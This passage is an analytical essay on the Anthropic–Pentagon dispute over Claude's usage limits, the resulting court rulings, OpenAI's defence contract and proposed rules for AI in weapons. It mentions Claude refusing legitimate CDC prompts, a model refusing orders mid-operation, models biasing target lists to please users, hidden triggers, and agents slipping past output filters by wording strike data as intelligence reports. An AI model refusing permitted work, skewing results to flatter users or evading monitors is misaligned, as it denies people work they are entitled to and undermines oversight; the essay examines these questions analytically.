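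Developers of narrow software also have this influence, but less of it. A classifier's engineers decide which vehicles it can identify by choosing its labels, and the buyer can read the list of labels. A buyer cannot check a language model in the same way, because nobody can list everything that training has inclined it to do.

### What the developer controls after delivery

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes three layers of protection for the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and has customers agree to a usage policy.

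Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov, its version for national security customers. The model's monitoring software gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the software couldn't block anything. The usage policy was only a contract term, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Once a model was delivered, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. To update it, the company had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested before approving it for operations.

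After delivery, Anthropic's only influence on the model's answers came from training, which can be enough to interrupt a user's work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or negligence.

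### From a contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025, during talks about a new Pentagon platform, officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

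Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. In the company's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

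In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the Pentagon's demand the day before the deadline. He called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. Common Dreams reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called the demand "a simple, commonsense request" and said no company would dictate the terms of operational decisions.

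On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Two formal designations followed on 3 March under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

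In a four-page memo setting out the Pentagon's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that its terms restricted the Pentagon more than the law does, and that it had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the case linked this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the designations, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

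On 4 March, the day after the formal designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for the company on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that it targets covert acts and hacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued only that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin also found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

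The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation during an active war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic had argued that it had no remote kill switch, but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

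In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it requires deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

The two rulings are legally compatible. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California result under the narrower law. The rulings differ more in which model they consider. Lin concentrated on the model already in service, which Anthropic couldn't alter, while the appeals court considered the next one, which Anthropic would train. The appeals court is right that a military customer has to keep accepting new versions, but the Pentagon tests each one and decides when to use it, which removes much of the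 risk. Testing can miss some problems, such as a rare hidden trigger, but this is true with every supplier. On the majority's reading, any company that trains a model's behaviour could be said to manipulate it, so the law does little to separate risky developers from safe ones.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

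### What Anthropic meant by "fully autonomous weapons"

Amodei defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets automatically, with people "out of the loop entirely". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also covers weapons that select and engage targets, but its definition is broader because it includes those that a supervisor can stop.

The difference matters in case D, where strikes go ahead unless an officer vetoes them within 30 seconds. The chain is autonomous under the directive, but Anthropic's limit might not have applied because the officer isn't clearly out of the loop "entirely". Case B fits the definition better, since nobody approves any of the vehicles the drones attack. If giving the original order counted as being in the loop, no weapon would ever be fully autonomous. The scope of the contract phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", is also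 uncertain. It plausibly excludes a ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself, which "fully autonomous weapons" would include.

Neither phrase covers case C, in which an officer approves a list that a model wrote. In his statement, Amodei mentioned intelligence analysis and operational planning as existing uses of Claude and did not object to either. Claude's reported work in the Iran war was therefore compatible with the limit on weapons, if officers really ordered each strike.

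Anthropic also didn't present its limit on weapons as permanent. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current models weren't reliable enough, and he offered joint research to improve them. This limit resembles Cummings's proposed moratorium, though Cummings would bar generative AI from all weapon control. Anthropic based its surveillance limit more on a gap in the law. For example, Amodei wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine those records into a picture of anyone's life.

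### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. One of the red lines in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) prohibits using the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems".

The contract language on the same page is much weaker. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The contract cites Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't generally require human control. Under the directive, senior officials can approve a weapon that picks its own targets. If they approved the drones in case B, the clause would bar OpenAI's model from directing them only if some other rule required human control.

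The contract cites the directive only for the rule that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass rigorous testing. That rule presupposes that the Pentagon will put AI in such systems. In *Perfectly Transparent*, the blogger drew337494 also notes that the cited language requires testing but does not forbid the weapons.

OpenAI maintains that the current standards would still apply even if the Pentagon later loosened its policy, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today. But the current directive already permits autonomous weapons. The published wording also gives a date only for the directive, in the sentence about testing, while the clause on human control refers to policy in general.

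The two sides did agree on firmer terms for surveillance. On 2 March they added language against deliberate tracking of Americans, including through purchased personal data. This addresses the gap Amodei had described, although words such as "deliberate" still leave room for accidental collection. They added nothing comparable about weapons.

| Wording | Case B: drones choose the vehicles | Case C: an officer approves a list | Case D: strikes go ahead unless vetoed |
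|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's definition | Barred | Allowed | Unclear, since an officer can veto |
| OpenAI's red line | Barred | Allowed | Barred |
| OpenAI's contract clause | Barred only where a rule requires human control | Allowed | Barred only where a rule requires human control |

### Does the cloud keep a model out of weapons?

OpenAI backs up the contract with other safeguards. It runs the model on cloud servers, surrounds it with its own safety software, and keeps security-cleared staff "in the loop". These staff are engineers and researchers who help the government and improve the systems. For a weapon, "in the loop" usually means that a person approves targets, but the published terms don't give OpenAI's staff that role. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself, so a cloud-only agreement rules such weapons out.

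Case D is a counterexample. Every agent in the chain could run in a data centre, because the rocket needs only coordinates and the launcher can receive them over a network. A few seconds of delay would hardly matter with a 30-second countdown.

In case B, the cloud model could turn the commander's order into a list of target types and a search plan before launch, then send both to drones that carry an ordinary classifier. If the link failed a minute later, the drones would still find and attack vehicles by themselves. They would be autonomous weapons, and the cloud model would have chosen what they attack. If the link held, the model could also direct them in flight. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 140 metres while it waits five seconds for an answer, which is acceptable if it is circling over a road.

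Cloud-only deployment excludes one version of case B, in which the large model itself makes new plans after jamming has cut the link. This restriction matters because armed forces want autonomy largely for when the link is cut, but it still allows other designs of autonomous weapons.

OpenAI's control of the servers may be a better safeguard than their location. The company can filter what the model receives and writes, and it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. A filter could easily catch an agent that calls a function named "fire". It would have more trouble if the agent wrote only "truck on the north road, probably a launcher", which looks like an ordinary intelligence report, and the Pentagon's own program turned that text into an order. To recognise case D, OpenAI would have to know what happens to the model's output.

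A model can also run in a cloud without its developer having any control over it, as Claude Gov did. According to the two companies, OpenAI kept more technical access than Anthropic had, even though Michael's memo treated such access as a reason to exclude Anthropic. Technical risk alone therefore can't explain why the Pentagon treated them differently. Its better argument is that a supplier that has accepted its terms poses less risk than one that is fighting them.

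### A safeguard or a veto

One argument for private limits is that developers know their models well. In a January email to the Pentagon, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from understanding its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and did not second-guess the military's expertise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had worried that commanders might overestimate a machine whose limits its programmers know. A usage restriction is one way to pass that knowledge on to commanders. Such restrictions matter more when public rules are as loose as the American directive and the Geneva elements, because a supplier's refusal may then be the only firm limit on a particular use.

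This argument supports warnings and published failure rates more clearly than it supports bans. A developer may know how often its model reports a vehicle that isn't there, but not how an attack using that model compares with the alternatives on a given battlefield. Limits set by a developer are also easy to escape, because a customer that dislikes them can switch to a competitor, as the Pentagon did.

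The Pentagon's main objection is that the elected government, rather than a model's developer, should decide whether to accept the risk of a lawful use. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court's majority agreed it is "the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance such risks. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary, but neither has comparable power over a company's usage policy. There is also a practical problem, because a force that buys models from five companies might have to follow five sets of private rules in one operation.

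This objection is strong against a company that rules on particular missions, but much weaker against a fixed limit that everyone knows before purchase, because the commander can plan around it or the buyer can choose another supplier. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer said that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

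A developer that decides on exceptions to its usage limits case by case can gain something close to a veto over military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. They may have meant this as flexibility, but it would have involved a company executive in a military decision during an operation. Anthropic maintains that its limits concern "high-level usage areas" and that operational decisions belong to the military. The District Court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in those decisions beyond its usage policies. A rule that needs exceptions would be easier to defend if the two sides agreed on them before an operation began.

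The supply-chain label raises a separate problem because it punishes a supplier for proposing limits that the Pentagon could simply have declined. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If other companies reach the same conclusion, they may stop proposing limits, including some that the Pentagon would have accepted.

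### A refusal during an operation

Michael feared that Anthropic would switch Claude off during a mission. The California record shows that the company couldn't do this to a model already in service. But a model's training can still lead it to refuse an order without anyone at the company intervening.

Suppose an officer orders the drones in case B to attack a column of armoured ambulances. If the model refuses and the drones fly home, the refusal has prevented a war crime. Now suppose a model assigns interceptors on a ship and a missile is 20 seconds away. If the model refuses because it has interpreted the order as a request to help kill people, the crew may die. A refusal is safest when the weapon's inaction would cause no harm, which is more often true of an attack than of a defence.

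Refusals are also unreliable protection. A model may refuse an order in one wording and carry it out in another, and an officer in a hurry will probably try again. Testers can make refusals less surprising by giving the model thousands of realistic orders and recording which ones it refuses. The crew can then plan for the known refusals, much as they would for a label missing from a classifier. They also need a way to continue without the model when doing nothing would be dangerous.

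Subtler effects of training are harder to handle because they don't produce a visible refusal. In case C, a model trained to be cautious around hospitals might rank a nearby command post 380th on a list of 400, where no officer would look. A model trained to please its users might move up the targets they seem to expect. Michael's memo warned of "hidden biases", which is a reasonable concern about any such model, but it gave no evidence that Claude was worse than others.

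A developer that trains a model and hands it over has helped design the weapon, as engineers always have, but doesn't take part in the decision to attack. The developer does take part in that decision if it can change the model during an operation or must approve an exception. Even if it does neither, the commander's control can weaken if training has given the model tendencies that the commander doesn't know about.

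### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. The licence may forbid military use, but the developer can't see who is running the model and can't stop them. The published model still has the refusals it was trained to give, but a military with competent engineers can remove many of them by training the model further.

Limits set by developers therefore have the least effect on munitions, which were both companies' greatest stated concern. A drone's computer needs a small model, and the small models that Barkley and colleagues tested ran offline on a laptop, where no developer could control their use. A company that refuses to supply its largest model can make a headquarters system like case D harder to build, but it can do much less to prevent case A, in which a vision-language model replaces the classifier on a munition.

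Open weights give commanders some control. They can keep the version they tested for as long as they like, and no supplier can withdraw it or replace it with one that behaves differently. If they need a better model, their own engineers can train it without accepting anyone's usage policy.

But those engineers also take over the developer's work. A hidden trigger learned from the original training data remains in the downloaded model, and removing refusals may unintentionally change other behaviour. If the retrained model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the army's engineers will have to explain why, though they may never have seen most of its training data.

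## Proposed changes to definitions and rules

A developer's limits bind only its own customers, and an armed force that dislikes them can switch suppliers or download an open-weight model. Anyone who wants firmer limits has to change government rules. Current proposals range from clarifying a few words in the American directive to negotiating a treaty, and their supporters disagree about whether the rules should treat AI as a special case.

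### The order to update Directive 3000.09

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in all national security agencies. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon had apparently published no new version, which leaves the January 2023 text in force. That text, issued two months after the release of ChatGPT, has no rules specific to generative models or agents.

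The memorandum doesn't prescribe new definitions of autonomous weapons. It requires the update to fit a general policy, under which every AI technology the agencies adopt must have four properties:

- Reliability: the system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness: it keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended operating conditions.
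- Steerability: people can shape its "internal behavior" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability: people can monitor its operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

Steerability makes much more sense for a trained model than for older software. Engineers change what a Harpy attacks by editing its signal library, and the weapon has no other behaviour to shape. Armed forces hope generative models will provide robustness outside the intended conditions, but testers are least able to verify that property.

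The four properties apply to all AI, so unlike the directive, they cover case C, in which an officer approves a list that a model wrote. But they concern the software and require little of the officer, so a headquarters with a reliable model would pass even if its officer approved everything. Controllability also has no deadline. Under a literal reading, staff could satisfy it by correcting the model after a strike on a school. Case D passes easily because the duty officer can watch the countdown and veto the strike. The drones in case B pass during jamming only if corrections between missions count. If the Pentagon adds controllability to the directive, it should specify that people must be able to act before the weapon does.

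Much of the memorandum is about controlling suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. These rules extend concerns from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to all suppliers. Claude Gov seems to have met most of the requirements, since Anthropic couldn't alter it after delivery.

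In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of supporting constitutional rights in name only. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, fears that the Pentagon will write policy without thinking through the consequences, and that taking people out of the decision to kill will make wars easier to start. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous policy update as a Pentagon official, is less worried. He told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the update's drafters made it adaptable to new technology.

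A Pentagon official's statement in the same article is a good argument for at least some revision. The official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Since the directive also covers weapons that need no operator after launch, the official may have counted the person who launches the weapon as being in the loop, in which case the assurance means very little.

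Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, expects any policy on this technology to be out of date within six months, which favours frequent revision. But with annual reviews, the definition could change between a weapon's two senior reviews, which may be years apart. Outsiders may also see only part of the result, since the president ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days.

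Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command that will use these weapons. Hegseth announced it on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

### Updating the definitions without replacing them

Noah Tan argues in Just Security that the directive's categories are basically sound and need clarifying in two places.

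The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group". Because the directive's examples all use the word "particular", Tan infers that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but finds no rule on how closely the group must stay together. Tan also finds it unclear whether a commander who approved an attack on a tank formation would be responsible for an unlawful strike if the tanks scattered before the drones arrived.

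The directive also has no obvious category for AI agents that plan and carry out actions in several steps. Tan expects that autonomy may come to reside in a network of connected platforms more than in any single weapon.

These clarifications would not affect case A, because the munition's functions stay the same. Case B is already autonomous on a natural reading, but an owner who wanted to avoid senior review could argue that "the armour approaching the bridge" is a specific target group, which would make the drones semi-autonomous. A tighter definition would rule out that argument. An explicit rule on agents could also confirm that the whole chain in case D is one weapon system. Case C would remain outside the directive unless the Pentagon extended it to software that only advises.

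Tan also treats autonomy as partly a matter of choice, so a weapon that could act alone is not fully autonomous if its owner doesn't let it. This is a weakness because outsiders often can't tell what the owner chose. For example, some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2 attack drone autonomously, without a data link to the operator. STM, its Turkish manufacturer, disputes this and maintains that a human operator fully performs the drone's precision strikes. Clearer categories would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about how the forces used the drone. A generative model makes the problem worse, since its owner's choice may be one sentence in its instructions, which somebody can rewrite afterwards undetected unless the system keeps a log.

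### The Senate's draft law

A requirement to keep such logs is among the proposals that the Senate's armed services committee put into its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets American military policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the framework. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that designers must enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would have to:

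- allow human operators to supervise them
- include methods for intervening or terminating
- have fail-safes that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- operate in line with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not try to stop autonomous weapons, and the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Arms Control Association describes the text as largely supportive of generative AI and agents.

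For case C, the most important provision concerns planning. NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That would cover the ranked list, even though no weapon selects anything. It would also cover the awkward version of case D, in which software plans the attack and human gunners fire at coordinates that nobody chose. The Senate text would cover both by placing a duty on planning, without enlarging the definition of a weapon.

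However, the bill doesn't specify what the required judgment involves, so a headquarters could count forty approvals in ten minutes as compliance. Minimum requirements for information, time and independent evidence would make it harder to comply without exercising real judgment.

"Ultimate human responsibility" has a similar weakness. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wanted to ensure that people retain authority over lethal force. But a commander can be responsible for a target list without having authority over it, as when a model adds fuel trucks to the list. The wording is most useful if "exercise" means that the commander must have enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame, because a looser reading would only establish whom to blame.

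**What a record of logic can contain.** The rule on records is simple for older weapons and gets harder as the software becomes more general:

| Weapon | Data behind a selection | Logic behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | The signal it measured | The library entry that matched |
| Munition with a classifier | The camera image | The score for each label and the threshold |
| Drones in case B | The order, maps, images, instructions and model version | The model's written reasoning, which may be incomplete |

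Engineers can store everything in the middle column, but the right-hand column is a problem for a generative model. Investigators could learn more about the model's logic by rerunning it on the stored inputs with one detail changed. If the truck in case D drops off the list whenever they remove a particular intercept, that intercept probably mattered. They would need the exact version of the model that the force used, and many runs, since the same input can produce different outputs. A law that required forces to preserve the inputs and the model would therefore achieve more than a law that required an explanation.

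Logs are also useful in decision-support systems. NOTUS attributes the American strike on the girls' school in Iran to a label that wrongly marked the school as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. A log could show when someone last checked the label, which programs passed it on, and whether the officer could see how old it was. A log wouldn't have saved the children, but it might help prevent a similar strike.

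**Limits of near-miss counts.** In case C, a near miss is a wrong target that an officer refuses. Suppose two headquarters each receive 1,000 proposed targets, 50 of them wrong. Officers at the first refuse 30 of the wrong targets and approve 20, while officers at the second refuse five and approve 45. If both report every near miss, anyone who compares only those reports will conclude that the second headquarters is six times safer, even though its officers approved more than twice as many wrong targets. The repository therefore needs figures from planted false entries, or from later checks of what each strike hit, before anyone can use it to compare units.

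Jamming complicates the supervision rule because it can cut operators off from their drones. If operators must be able to intervene throughout an attack, the rule excludes drones that keep hunting for targets after they lose contact. The committee seems unlikely to intend this, given its strong support for the technology. If a preset timer counts as a method of termination, nearly every design complies. Congress would have to choose between these readings or leave the choice to the Pentagon.

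There is also a shortage of testers. The draft makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This is the right standard, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. With new legal duties and a third of the money, the office could easily end up certifying systems without testing them.

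A less noticed section, from Kelly and the Republican senator Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the retention of essential military skills. These skills matter for oversight because an officer who has never built a target file by hand is poorly equipped to question one that a model wrote.

The Senate's rules are not yet law. The House committee's less detailed bill would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues. The full House passed a bill on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released text agreed by negotiators, which still had to pass both chambers. The procurement and research titles of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include "operational autonomy requirements" for unmanned surface vessels and standards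 for networked autonomous defences against small drones. No section heading in those two titles mentions human judgment, target-selection records or an incident repository.

Those headings don't show whether the Senate's rules survived, because Congress often puts such provisions in later titles. The previous year's act, for instance, covered autonomous weapons in section 1061. Lawfare reports that this section already gives Congress more oversight of the Pentagon's use of these weapons, including access to its legal analysis. The section would remain even if the negotiators had dropped everything else.

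Horowitz also wants Congress to enshrine in law "the centrality of the human in making the decision about the use of force". One clear advantage of a statute over the directive is that a defense secretary can't rewrite it in 90 days.

### A separate definition for AI-powered weapons

The American proposals mostly keep a technology-neutral definition and add duties to it. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead propose a separate category for "AI-powered" lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. They argue that the use of modern AI in these weapons creates unique risks, including unanticipated escalation, poor reliability in unfamiliar environments and the erosion of human oversight, and that existing frameworks do not distinguish them from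 conventional autonomous weapons.

They call their definition behaviour-based. The term can mislead, because the American and Geneva definitions also depend on what a weapon does. Those definitions are based on which functions the weapon performs without a person. The new one also depends on how the weapon is likely to behave, particularly how it is likely to go wrong.

The Harpy and the drones in case B belong to the same category today, although the drones are much harder to test. A separate category would let regulators set stricter requirements for the drones without also applying them to the Harpy.

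However, the category would probably not separate generative from narrow software, because a neural-network classifier is also modern AI and can also fail in unfamiliar terrain. In case A, both the old and new munitions would plausibly be AI-powered, so replacing the classifier would again leave the munition's category unchanged. Case B would fall inside the category, as would case D if regulators treated the chain as one weapon. Case C would stay outside, because the category includes only autonomous weapons and an officer orders each strike. The proposal would therefore sort the systems already in the regulated field without adding new ones.

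A definition that depends on risk is also circular. A manufacturer might claim that its model is perfectly reliable in unfamiliar places and so falls outside the category. Only thorough testing could verify this, but the category exists to determine which weapons need such testing. Erosion of oversight is an even harder criterion to apply because it depends on staffing and procedures as much as on the weapon, so the same drone might count as AI-powered in one brigade but not in a more careful one.

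Regulators could avoid the circularity by using a criterion they can check before testing, such as whether training data rather than written rules determine which objects a weapon attacks. That criterion would work for a few years, but definitions tied to a technique become outdated, as the Geneva group's short-lived wording about pre-determined target profiles showed. Cummings's proposed ban on generative AI in weapon control would also have to distinguish one kind of software from others.

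States could get most of the benefit more simply by keeping one neutral definition of which weapons the rules cover and requiring more testing for weapons whose behaviour is harder to predict. A Harpy would need little testing and case B a great deal, and nobody would have to decide whether a hybrid of rules and neural networks is "modern". Governments would also have no incentive to relabel their software to escape the rules.

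### Mindful human control

Arthur Holland Michel argued in 2026 that the vocabulary itself obscures the risk, and proposed the term "mindful human control".

The complaint about vocabulary has considerable merit. A defence ministry could truthfully announce that it has no autonomous weapons and keeps a human in the loop for every strike, while its officers approve a model's list at twenty seconds per name. The announcement would leave out how officers approve the strikes, which is what the public most needs to know. The Pentagon official's assurance to NOTUS has the same defect.

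"Mindful" ordinarily means that the person in control is paying attention. A rule on attention would matter most in case C, where the officer's attention is almost the only protection against a wrong entry, and for the duty officer in case D. It would matter less in case B, where nobody is looking at a particular vehicle when the drones attack, though it could still apply to the commander who checks the target types before launch.

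Attention is difficult to inspect, though. A ministry could order its officers to be mindful as easily as it now instructs them to exercise appropriate judgment. An auditor would need a measurable substitute, such as results from tests with planted false entries. Tan complains in Just Security that people use "meaningful human control", "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment" interchangeably, although some describe technical capacity and others military policy. A fourth phrase would help only if it came with a test that the other three lack.

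### A treaty with its legal force undecided

A domestic rule binds one country, and an army may hesitate to accept limits that its enemies don't share. In August 2026 the Red Cross and the United Nations renewed their appeal for binding international rules. The Red Cross has argued since 2021 for a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. It wants limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and frequency of attacks, and on the use of weapons where civilians are present. It also wants people to be able to supervise a weapon and switch it off in time.

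These rules would permit some versions of the four cases and forbid others. The munition in case A could remain lawful if it attacked only military objects such as tanks and its users confined it to a suitable place. In case B, the rules would exclude a model that invents target types in flight, because nobody can predict its effects. Drones that keep to an approved list of target types might be allowed in open country, but are unlikely to be allowed at a bridge full of traffic. Case D would need limits on which targets the agents may nominate, and people would need a real chance to intervene. The rules would not affect case C, because it involves no autonomous weapon.

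Of the Red Cross's proposals, the ban on targeting people is the most open to challenge because of generative models. If a model could one day recognise surrender or injury better than a frightened soldier can, the ban might lead to more deaths. Nobody has shown that a weapon can do this in combat, where some fighters would pretend to surrender. The Red Cross also argues on ethical grounds that a machine process should not decide who lives or dies, and better recognition wouldn't answer that objection.

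States could have agreed to negotiate such a treaty at the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate for a binding instrument. The conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The group will then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

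The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. Both descriptions are defensible. After more than ten years of talks, the group must now produce a text rather than just a list of possible elements, but any party that dislikes the text can still block its adoption as law.

Russia argues that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Campaigners sometimes underestimate the argument for relying on existing law. Attackers must verify targets and avoid excessive civilian harm whatever software their weapons use, so a general who sends unpredictable drones into a town already breaks the law. A new treaty might also base its limits on current machines and prohibit later ones that would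 spare more civilians.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Most participating governments argued that existing law was not designed for automated targeting decisions. The duty to verify targets is good evidence for their view, because the Red Cross and Sari disagree about how much of the legal judgment a machine may make. A commander planning case B would need to know which reading is correct. Existing law doesn't settle this, and repeating that it applies won't help, but more specific rules could.

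Specific rules would still be hard to enforce. Unlike counting missiles, inspecting a drone wouldn't show whether its crew will require human approval next year. That may depend on a menu setting or a sentence in a model's instructions, and no army will readily show its targeting logs to a rival. This weakens the case for a treaty but doesn't defeat it, because states also use treaties to guide their own lawyers and procurement officials, most of whom will follow the rules without inspections.

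Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. These states could move their text from Geneva to a forum where a majority can adopt it, but the United States and Russia would probably not join. If the talks stay in Geneva, both countries continue to take part, but each has a veto.

The new instrument may add little on generative models, whatever its legal force. Jurist's account of the conference records no proposal on generative AI or decision support. The Geneva group dropped the question of decision-support systems in 2024, but a delegation could reopen it by proposing a duty on planning like the one in the Senate's bill. Others could object that the group's mandate covers only autonomous weapons.
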